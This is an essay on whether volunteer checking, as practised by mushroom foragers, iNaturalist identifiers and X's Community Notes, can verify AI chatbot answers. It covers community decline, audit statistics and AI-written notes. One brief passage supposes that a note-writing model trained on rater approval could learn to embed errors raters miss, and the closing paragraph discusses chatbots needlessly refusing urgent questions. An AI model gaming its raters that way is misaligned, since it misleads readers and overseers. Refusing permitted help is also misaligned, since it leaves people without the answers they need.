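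There is no sign yet that people are posting less on iNaturalist. Its backlog has been growing, and its total has risen from about 250 million observations in June 2025, according to Scientific American, to more than 300 million. But nobody seems to have counted how many people who want a find identified before they eat it still go there or to a club.

### The easy questions go first

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to sort 54,600 sampled Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in popular subjects, where chatbots have the most material to draw on. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a similar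 pattern in the first months after the release, when questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% and those combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

The number of hard questions can fall even as their share rises. If the total falls by 90% while the hard share rises from 15% to 54%, the number of hard questions falls by almost two-thirds.

Beginners learn to identify mushrooms by answering easy requests, such as those about fly agarics. If people take all of these to chatbots instead, tired experts might welcome the shift towards difficult mushrooms such as webcaps, but beginners will have nothing to practise on and nobody will be learning to replace the experts.

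### Do askers still become identifiers?

SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University that followed seven sites in the same network as Stack Overflow from 2016 to 2025. They measured how many newcomers were still active a year after arriving.

| Sites | Newcomers active after a year, before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
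|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% |

Foraging has most in common with Cooking and Travel, which also depend on practical experience. Newcomers to those two sites became about a quarter less likely to stay. That is worrying, but much smaller than the drop of nearly half on the two sites where members mostly discuss code.

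By contrast, the share of highly active members who stayed on the code-heavy sites fell only from 57.7% to 54.1%, which could be chance, and on Cooking and Travel it rose. The number of core members on the code-heavy sites still fell because too few newcomers replaced those who left. In one diagram of who answered whom on the Data Science site, the connected core falls from 70 people in 2019 to four in 2024.

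Two findings about newcomers to Stack Overflow appear to conflict. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer members were leaving. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time posts fell by only 8% relative to other sites, while posts by people who had posted one to ten times before fell by more than a fifth. Both results make sense if newcomers still asked their first question on Stack Overflow but took the next one to a chatbot.

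AI might instead help people who mostly ask questions start answering them. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) followed Stack Overflow users who had mostly asked questions in the year before ChatGPT's release. In the year after, these users asked less and answered more, and their answers became more like ChatGPT's. The people they answered accepted a smaller share of their answers than before.

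Part of the change would probably have happened without AI, because people selected because they asked many questions one year tend to ask fewer the next. The fall in accepted answers is a better warning sign. On iNaturalist, a beginner who identifies other people's mushrooms by accepting the software's suggestions would increase the number of identifiers but not the number of independent checks.

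### Is iNaturalist recruiting fewer identifiers?

iNaturalist's survey of prolific identifiers in December 2025 seems to show a collapse in recruitment. A member who read the results in *Blog Post Discussion* worked out that an average of about 230 respondents had joined in each year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 150 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. The member took this as a sign that iNaturalist wasn't attracting and keeping identifiers as fast as observers.

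The same member also saw the problem with this reading, which is that only people with at least 2,000 identifications could take the survey. Someone who joined in mid-2021 had about four and a half years to reach that number and needed 37 identifications a month. Someone who joined in mid-2024 needed about 110 a month, and someone who joined in mid-2025 needed more than 330. The counts would fall in this way even if recruitment were steady.

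Another member suggested that people take a while to begin identifying seriously, although this member had "jumped in basically straight away". A third watched an online tutorial and began with annotations (labels for details such as an organism's life stage), finding them more approachable than naming species. Someone who joined in 2024 and started this slowly could easily be missing from the survey, even if they will become an excellent identifier.

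So these figures provide almost no evidence of a decline, and none that recruitment is healthy. iNaturalist could find out by counting from its records how many of each year's new members made 2,000 identifications within their first 12 months. It should count fungi identifiers separately, because a healthy supply of bird identifiers wouldn't help the walker.

### Do identifiers lose their skill?

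The best-known evidence that experts lose skill when they work with AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

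The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If doctors missed that many more growths because they had grown used to AI, the effect is large and alarmingly fast. But the study had no comparison group of centres that hadn't adopted AI, so other changes over those months could be responsible. The doctors were busier in the second period, when the study counted 1,382 examinations, including those that used AI. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Trials usually show that such systems raise detection, so heavier workloads or different patients may have lowered the second-period rates both with and without AI.

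Nobody seems to have run a similar test on naturalists. One commenter on *Keep your AI slop out of my scientific tools!*, a biology teacher's blog post about iNaturalist, says that identifiers there "learn" species from the software. They would be failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one, which is probably the greater danger for foragers. An expert who has cut open hundreds of mushrooms is unlikely to forget what a death cap's cup looks like, but a beginner who has relied on a phone to identify every find may never have looked for one.

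A mycological society could test this cheaply. At its annual foray, it could ask members to name the same set of preserved or photographed specimens each year without their phones, and to report how often they had used AI since the previous foray. If heavy users improved more slowly than other members with similar experience, that would be concerning, although people who find identification hard may also be more likely to use AI.

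### Do identifiers lose their motive?

Some experts may stop helping if a chatbot can produce an answer that looks as good as theirs. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland calls this "signal compression". InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports that Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that high-reputation users began leaving at an accelerating rate after generative AI became widely available. Less established contributors still tended to leave first, but their departures didn't speed up in the same way.

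The evidence that experts left is stronger than the evidence of why. They may also have left because there were fewer questions worth answering, or because they were angry with the company. Du found that regulars mostly stayed on seven related sites, which is another reason not to assume that experts everywhere feel devalued.

iNaturalist's identifiers also seem to want something a chatbot can't easily take away. In the December 2025 survey, according to the WA Naturalists' Club, the most popular reason for identifying was "To learn and become a better naturalist", with 1,522 votes from nearly 2,500 people. Accurate data and giving back to the community came next. A person who identifies webcaps to get better at webcaps still gets the practice if a chatbot can name them too. Someone who mainly enjoys being needed has more to lose.

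### The dispute over Google's money

iNaturalist itself angered its volunteers when it announced its $1.5 million grant from Google on 10 June 2025. The new tool would explain the site's suggestions and show how to tell similar species apart, apparently by drawing on comments that identifiers had written over the years.

Members objected within hours, partly because they feared invented explanations. Scientific American reports that many also criticized the energy and water that generative AI consumes. Others feared that people would treat the AI's names as authoritative and value taxonomists' work less. In the forum thread *What is this*, a member argued that iNaturalist could become dependent on Google's free computing and then have to pay whatever Google charged. The biology teacher thought the idea was pointless because iNaturalist already had "a kind of distributed human intelligence".

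The case for the grant was reasonable too. Learning why a mushroom is a death cap, rather than just seeing the name, may help a beginner recognize the next one. Useful explanations are scattered through millions of old comments, where few people will find them. One reader of the blog post also pointed out that iNaturalist had used AI to suggest names for years without members demanding its removal.

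iNaturalist apologized for communicating badly. It promised not to replace its human system of identification or to give Google special access to members' data, and said it would drop the demonstration if it proved unhelpful, inaccurate or too damaging to the environment. Its director, Scott Loarie, wrote that there was "no way we're going to unleash AI generated slop onto the site". Some members remained unhappy because the replies didn't make clear whether iNaturalist still intended to use generative AI.

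The grant required a demonstration by the end of 2025. That December, iNaturalist released one "related to scaling identification expertise", probably the promised tool in a changed form. The plan for 2026 became the system described earlier for searching identifiers' remarks. This is a good compromise on accuracy, since a search can return an unhelpful remark but can't invent one. It does less to address concerns about dependence on Google.

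Some members said they would delete their accounts, and a commenter on the blog post knew of regular donors who had stopped giving. Nobody has published a count of the identifiers who left, but the episode shows that volunteers care how others use their work. A company that sends chatbot users to a community for free checking, and then trains its next model on the replies, should expect a similar reaction.

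### Can apps bring people in?

AI may also lead more people to become naturalists. Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, identifies birds from their songs or from photographs. Seek, iNaturalist's app for beginners, identifies plants, animals and fungi through a phone's camera and doesn't require an account. Many people who would never have bought a field guide or gone to a club meeting can now learn the name of a bird in their garden. Some will become curious about other birds, and a few may eventually help other people identify what they find.

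iNaturalist's own growth fits this hopeful account. It has offered computer vision suggestions since 2017, and in that time it has gained millions of observers and the average insect identifier has become much more active. But smartphones and the pandemic also sent people outdoors with cameras, so the growth doesn't show how many identifiers the suggestions recruited.

Two readers of the biology teacher's post had different experiences. One moved to Malaysia and began posting sightings of the wildlife around the house, each with a tentative name, and usually got several suggestions within a day. This reader was learning the local species and getting to know others interested in them, and had recently started on fungi. The other photographed a frightening insect, which the software correctly identified as a wasp that hunts cicadas. This reader was relieved to learn that it wasn't aggressive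 and "didn't really use the app a whole lot more".

The second reader got exactly what they wanted, but a fast, correct answer can satisfy someone's curiosity before they meet anybody. People are more likely to join a community if the next step in using a tool leads them to others, as it does on iNaturalist. The teacher's students have to create an iNaturalist account, find a living thing and report its Latin name. A chatbot conversation usually doesn't lead to other people, though a company could change that by offering to post the user's photographs to a community.

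An app could easily test whether this works. It could invite a random half of its new users to join a local group or name a few easy finds, then count how many in each half were identifying finds for others two years later.

### Why a decline would show late

A community can lose much of its recruitment and look healthy for years. Suppose a mushroom community has 1,000 identifiers, loses 20% of them each year and recruits 200. The 200 recruits exactly replace the 200 who leave. In general, if *N* is this year's number and *R* is the number of recruits, next year's number is

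0.8*N* + *R*,

and the community settles at 5*R*.

Now suppose that chatbots halve recruitment to 100 a year. The community is heading for 500 identifiers, but after *t* years it still has

500 + 500 × 0.8ᵗ.

After three years the total is 756. Someone looking only at that figure might conclude that chatbots had done moderate damage, even though recruitment had halved at the start.

The table compares this with a community that still recruits 200 people a year but loses 30% of its identifiers instead of 20%, perhaps because they have lost their motive.

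| Years after the change | Recruitment halves | Yearly losses rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | 756 | 781 |
| 5 | 664 | 723 |
| 10 | 554 | 676 |
| Eventually | 500 | 667 |

For the first few years, the two communities have nearly the same total number of identifiers, although one needs to attract beginners and the other needs to keep its experts. The number of identifiers who joined in the past three years is a better early sign. When recruitment halves, that number falls from 488 to 244 by the third year, while the total falls by only a quarter.

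Training makes the delay longer. If a newcomer takes three years to become a competent identifier, everyone who qualifies in the first three years joined before chatbots changed anything. The total would stay at 1,000 for those three years and fall to 756 only after six. ChatGPT is four years old, and chatbots that can name many mushrooms from a photograph are newer, so a steady number of mushroom identifiers today would not be very reassuring.

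Small specialities are more fragile than these averages suggest. If only one person in the walker's region knows its pale *Amanita* species, and that person has the same 20% chance of leaving each year, they have a 49% chance of leaving within three years. A community of 1,000 identifiers might not notice the loss until someone asked about a difficult mushroom and the only replies came from people who had asked a chatbot.

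## Could such checks cover AI answers on other subjects?

The habits of mushroom clubs could cover some AI answers on other subjects, but few subjects suit them as well as wild organisms do. Checking a find works because five conditions usually hold:

- Other people can inspect the evidence, either the mushroom itself or good photographs of it.
- Somebody can settle the answer. A mushroom belongs to the same species whatever people think of it, and a spore print or DNA test can often end a dispute. Without that, agreement may be no more than a shared opinion.
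- Enough people know the subject and are willing to help.
- The asker has time to wait. A correct answer is no use after the meal.
- People obey a rule about what to do in the meantime. Foragers throw a doubtful mushroom away, which costs them only some food.

### Code, symptoms and legal questions

Computer code gives checkers the best evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot for a website login program can send the whole program to a stranger, who can run it within minutes. But running a program shows only what it does with the inputs somebody tries. The login page may accept every correct password, reject every wrong one, and still let in an attacker who types a database command into the password box. An expert who reads the code may spot this flaw, but a beginner who tests the page probably won't.

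Programming has too few experts willing to check AI-written code, and it has no general equivalent of the foragers' rule. Stack Overflow's volunteers couldn't keep up with ChatGPT's answers, and they never see most of the code that chatbots write now. The closest equivalent to the foragers' rule is many companies' requirement that a second programmer approve a change before release. People who work alone have no such rule, and they have little reason to wait for a check if a program seems to work.

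Medical symptoms meet fewer of the conditions. If the walker asks about chest pain, the most important evidence is inside the walker's body. Strangers can read a description or look at a photograph of a rash, but they can't listen to a heart or test blood. Many symptoms also go away before anybody learns the cause, and with chest pain there may be no time for a second opinion. Seeing a doctor is a safe option, but it is a much greater burden than discarding a mushroom, and France's poison centres have found that sending everyone to a professional delays care for people who need it urgently.

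Crowds do better with general medical claims, which people can compare with published research. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that medical professionals examined 205 notes about COVID-19, which users of the social network X had written to correct posts, and judged 97% of them accurate. But whether a chest pain is dangerous depends on the person who has it, unlike the general question of whether a vaccine causes a disease.

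The answer to a legal question may be unsettled. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit. The tenant can post the lease, but the landlord may tell a different story, and publishing private letters could harm the tenant's case. A statute settles some of these questions, but others have no certain answer until a judge decides, and another judge might have decided differently. The test of chatbots on Colombian law could score them only because its multiple-choice questions came with an answer key.

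Legal disputes usually last long enough for a second opinion. But while someone unsure about a mushroom can throw it away, a tenant who does nothing may miss a deadline and lose the deposit. Reddit's advice communities, including those on law, stayed busy after ChatGPT's release, but their activity doesn't show how often their replies are right.

### How Community Notes decides

The largest crowd check outside natural history is X's Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch in January 2021. Contributors write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. The public sees a note only if, as X puts it, "enough contributors from different points of view" find it helpful. By June 2026, 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note.

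Birdwatch originally recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It predicts each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

- μ is how generous raters are in general, and iᵤ is how much more or less generous this rater is.
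- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which software estimates from the pattern of ratings. In practice they largely match left and right in politics.
- iₙ is the note's own helpfulness, after allowing for everything else. The note can appear if this score is above 0.4.

Suppose raters on one side have a viewpoint of +1, raters on the other have −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for everyone. Ninety raters from the first side all find a note helpful, and ten from the second side all find it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings if fₙ is 0.5 and iₙ is 0.3, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden despite 90% approval. If 70% of each side had found it helpful, fₙ would be 0 and iₙ would be 0.5, so the note would appear. (This leaves out a penalty that lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.)

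The formula makes sense where mistakes come from taking sides, because opponents are unlikely to make the same ones. It would do little to catch mushroom misidentifications, since a conservative and a progressive can both mistake a death cap for a termite mushroom. It is therefore better suited to checking a chatbot's answers about elections than its answers about code.

Organized groups can still try to vote notes down. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note against a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that earned "helpful" status in about three hours. A Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove the appeal caused this, but researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

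### How many notes appear, and how soon

Most notes never appear. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of notes written since the start of 2024 had "helpful" status, while 87.1% were still waiting for enough agreement. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. Of the notes that appeared, 30.2% later disappeared, and only 7% of all the notes appeared and stayed.

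A low share of helpful notes isn't bad in itself, because some notes should fail. The larger problem is that the crowd usually reaches no verdict. Notes in small languages have the same problem as rare webcaps, because few people can judge them. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison of languages, found that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no notes with "helpful" status. This is partly due to the small number of notes, since a language with only five would often have no helpful ones even if one note in ten succeeded.

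The notes that do appear are often late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and the display of its note, while the average half-life of a post's reposts is 6.25 hours. If reposting keeps halving at that pace, about 87% of reposts come before the note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note took a median of 10.4 hours and a verdict took another 7.2. With delays like these, a walker who planned to cook a mushroom that evening would get the answer the next day.

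This delay may explain why studies of the notes' effects disagree. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that reposts drop by 46% once a post has a note. But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no reduction in engagement and suggested delay as one reason. Both findings can be true, because if 87% of reposts come before the note, cutting the rest by 46% prevents only about 6% of the total. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), one research team reported a 61% reduction in spread and later found no effect on engagement.

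NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that the vast majority of the false claims it examined before the November 2026 US midterms got no Community Note on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

### Notes written by AI

More than half of the wait for a health note passes before anyone writes it, and AI can shorten that part. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI systems write notes, with only human raters deciding which ones appear. X has worked this way since September 2025.

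Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the company's own AI writer wrote 41% of the proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that appeared, while using only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Indicator, which follows the trend from outside through its *AI Community Notes tracker*, reports that eight bots write half of the notes. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, adds that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. So X now drafts about half of the corrections on its own site, although it still needs the raters' approval to show them.

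In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters of all political leanings gave the AI notes better ratings on average than the human ones. Yet only 13% of the AI notes appeared, compared with 18% of the human notes. This was partly because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings.

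A rating of "helpful" doesn't show that a note is true. A rater may approve of a neutral tone and a respectable source without opening the link, much as iNaturalist's observers press Agree without checking similar species. SpaceXAI also trains one of its writing models on what raters previously found helpful. If raters tend to miss the same kinds of error, the model may learn to write notes that contain them.

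The shortage is now of raters rather than writers. Arora and colleagues found that the number of notes grew 1.59 times between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. X limits the burden on raters by tying each AI writer's daily quota to its record, which is the number of its notes that raters found helpful, minus those they found unhelpful, divided by the total. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. SpaceXAI's writer also deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

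A mushroom identification community could set a similar quota for a company whose chatbot sends it users. The company could refer more people next month if those it referred this month provided clear pictures of the stem base, and fewer if they didn't. This would give volunteers some control over their workload.

### From public posts to private chats

Community Notes can check posts because they are public, but a chatbot's answers are private. Some trials may have tested crowd checking on chatbot answers, but the best-documented work concerns public posts. Reusing existing checks is the part of that work that would transfer most easily.

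Arora and colleagues found that 140 of 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X were repeated on Bluesky, another social network. They built software that attaches the existing note to the new post, which would cost about $151 in AI fees per million posts. In a test, 72.6% of the notes it attached applied to the post.

A chatbot company could do the same with questions. Volunteers would vet an answer once, and the chatbot would give it to everyone who asked the same thing. This would work for "Are raw morels poisonous?" or "How long does a landlord here have to return a deposit?" but not for "What is this mushroom?", because every asker has a different specimen. The chatbot would also have to match questions much more accurately than a social network matches notes. A misplaced note is a nuisance, but someone who has picked a different mushroom could be poisoned if they follow a vetted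 answer about cooked morels.

### Check everything, the dangerous part or a sample

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month about wild mushrooms, and an expert needs three minutes to check one. Checking every answer once would take 50,000 hours a month, or the work of about 300 full-time experts. The checks would protect everyone who waited for them, but the experts would spend most of their time on easy cases, and many people use a chatbot because they don't want to wait.

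Volunteer science projects save work by assigning more people to difficult cases than to easy ones. In *Is That a Duiker or Dik Dik Next to the Giraffe?* (2021), Ahuja, Rosser and Grover note that two or three people may be enough to classify a photograph of a giraffe, while ambiguous pictures often need many more. In *Floating Forests* (2018), by Rosenthal, Byrnes and colleagues, volunteers traced kelp on satellite images. At least four people looked at each image, and if any of them saw kelp, the total rose to 15.

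One of the kelp images shows how much depends on the number of people who must agree. Experts had marked 567 of its pixels as kelp. Accepting every pixel that at least one volunteer marked caught 505 of them but added 710 false ones. Requiring all 15 volunteers to agree caught only 147 and added no false ones. Across the project, requiring about four of 15 to agree gave the best balance. For a mushroom that someone wants to eat, one warning should be enough to reject it. This also saves work, since nobody has to check a rejected mushroom again.

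Checking only the dangerous answers takes far fewer people, but someone has to recognize them. That is fairly easy when the question is "Can I eat this?" but harder with code, because a request for a login page looks routine. If software selects which answers to check, nobody checks the dangerous ones it misses.

Auditing a random sample avoids the problem of selection. If auditors check *n* random answers and a share *p* are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

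1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

If 5% of a random sample of 1,000 answers are wrong, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so checkers don't need a larger sample as that total grows.

An audit can find no errors even when some answers are wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random answers is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so a clean audit is compatible with about 3,000 wrong answers per million.

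| Answers audited | Margin if 5% are wrong | Highest error rate compatible with finding none | Hours of checking, one opinion each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | about 3% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | about 0.3% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | about 0.03% | 500 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 points | about 0.003% | 5,000 |

A few mycological societies could easily audit 1,000 answers, enough to compare chatbots or to notice that a new version had become much worse. But an audit of that size can't show that a chatbot is safe to rely on when deciding what to eat. To show that deadly errors occur in fewer than one answer in a million, auditors would have to check about three million answers and find no such error, which would take 150,000 hours.

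Answers that nobody can judge may weaken an audit more than a small sample does. Partway through its first accuracy experiment, iNaturalist had reviews for 680 of 1,000 observations. The share of correct labels was somewhere between 59.8%, if all the unreviewed or uncertain ones were wrong, and 98.1%, if they were all right. An audit of chatbots would have the same problem with photographs that don't show enough to judge the answer, and chatbots are probably wrong most often on those.

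Only the company that runs a chatbot can draw a random sample of its users' questions, and it would need their permission to show the conversations to volunteers. Outsiders can put their own questions to a chatbot, as Quesma did, but they have to guess what users ask and how bad their photographs are.

The main limitation of an audit is that it doesn't protect individual users. Nobody checks the walker's answer unless it is in the sample, and even then the result may come weeks after the walker has eaten.

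The best design is therefore to have volunteers check the answers that software flags as dangerous and auditors sample the rest to find out what the software misses. If the software leaves 990,000 of the million answers unflagged and auditors find no dangerous ones in a sample of 1,000, the unflagged answers could still include nearly 3,000 dangerous ones a month.

### Blind checks, pay and the duty to act

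The first checker shouldn't see the AI's answer, since even experienced radiologists have followed wrong AI suggestions. This is simple when the task is to identify a mushroom. A code reviewer has to inspect the answer itself, but can write tests from the original request before reading the program. A lawyer can list the relevant rules and deadlines before reading the chatbot's advice.

Hiding the AI's answer from checkers has two drawbacks. Answering from scratch takes longer than reviewing an answer, and the checker may miss a rare species that the AI could have suggested. A reasonable compromise is to hide the answer in every audit and in a random tenth of ordinary checks, then reveal it after the checker has answered and record whether they change their mind. If people who saw the answer first agree with it much more often than those who didn't, agreement in ordinary checks is weaker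 evidence that the answer is right than it seems.

An AI company could afford to pay checkers. Four opinions on each of 1,000 answers would take 200 hours, or $8,000 at $40 an hour. Ahuja and colleagues mention that paid labelling projects sometimes hire two screened workers and add a third only if they disagree, which would cost a little over half as much. But paying per answer rewards haste, and paying checkers for matching the majority rewards copying. Paying by the hour and accepting "nobody can tell from this" as a result would avoid both problems. Money might also put off volunteers who identify mushrooms to learn, so some clubs may prefer that the payment go to the club.

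Public credit is cheaper, but may not keep people contributing. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new Community Notes contributors whose first note scored just above the 0.4 threshold for publication with those whose first note fell just short. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, but it was unclear whether publication made people more likely to write again. Retention has also fallen, with 40% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

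These checks don't help if the developer can ignore the findings. On X, a note appears automatically when its score from raters passes the threshold, but people who check chatbots can't make a company act on what they find. A company that sends its users to a community should agree beforehand what it will do with bad results. It could promise, for example, to stop giving verdicts on edibility if an audit finds more than a set number of poisonous mushrooms that its chatbot called edible. It could also warn the people who received those answers. Because death cap symptoms are delayed, even a warning after the meal could get someone to hospital sooner.

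Companies could fairly object that amateurs make mistakes too, so an independent mycologist with the specimen should decide disputed cases. A developer might also fix only the questions in the audit, which is a reason to draw a new sample each time. Getting companies to take part would be harder, because a company that must act on bad results has a reason not to let anyone sample its answers. A voluntary promise may therefore attract only the companies that expect to do well, and covering the others would probably take a law.

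A developer could also meet its duty by having the chatbot refuse to answer. That would be an improvement for questions like "Can I eat this?" But someone with a worrying symptom or a legal deadline could then get no advice, so audits on those subjects should count needless refusals as errors.
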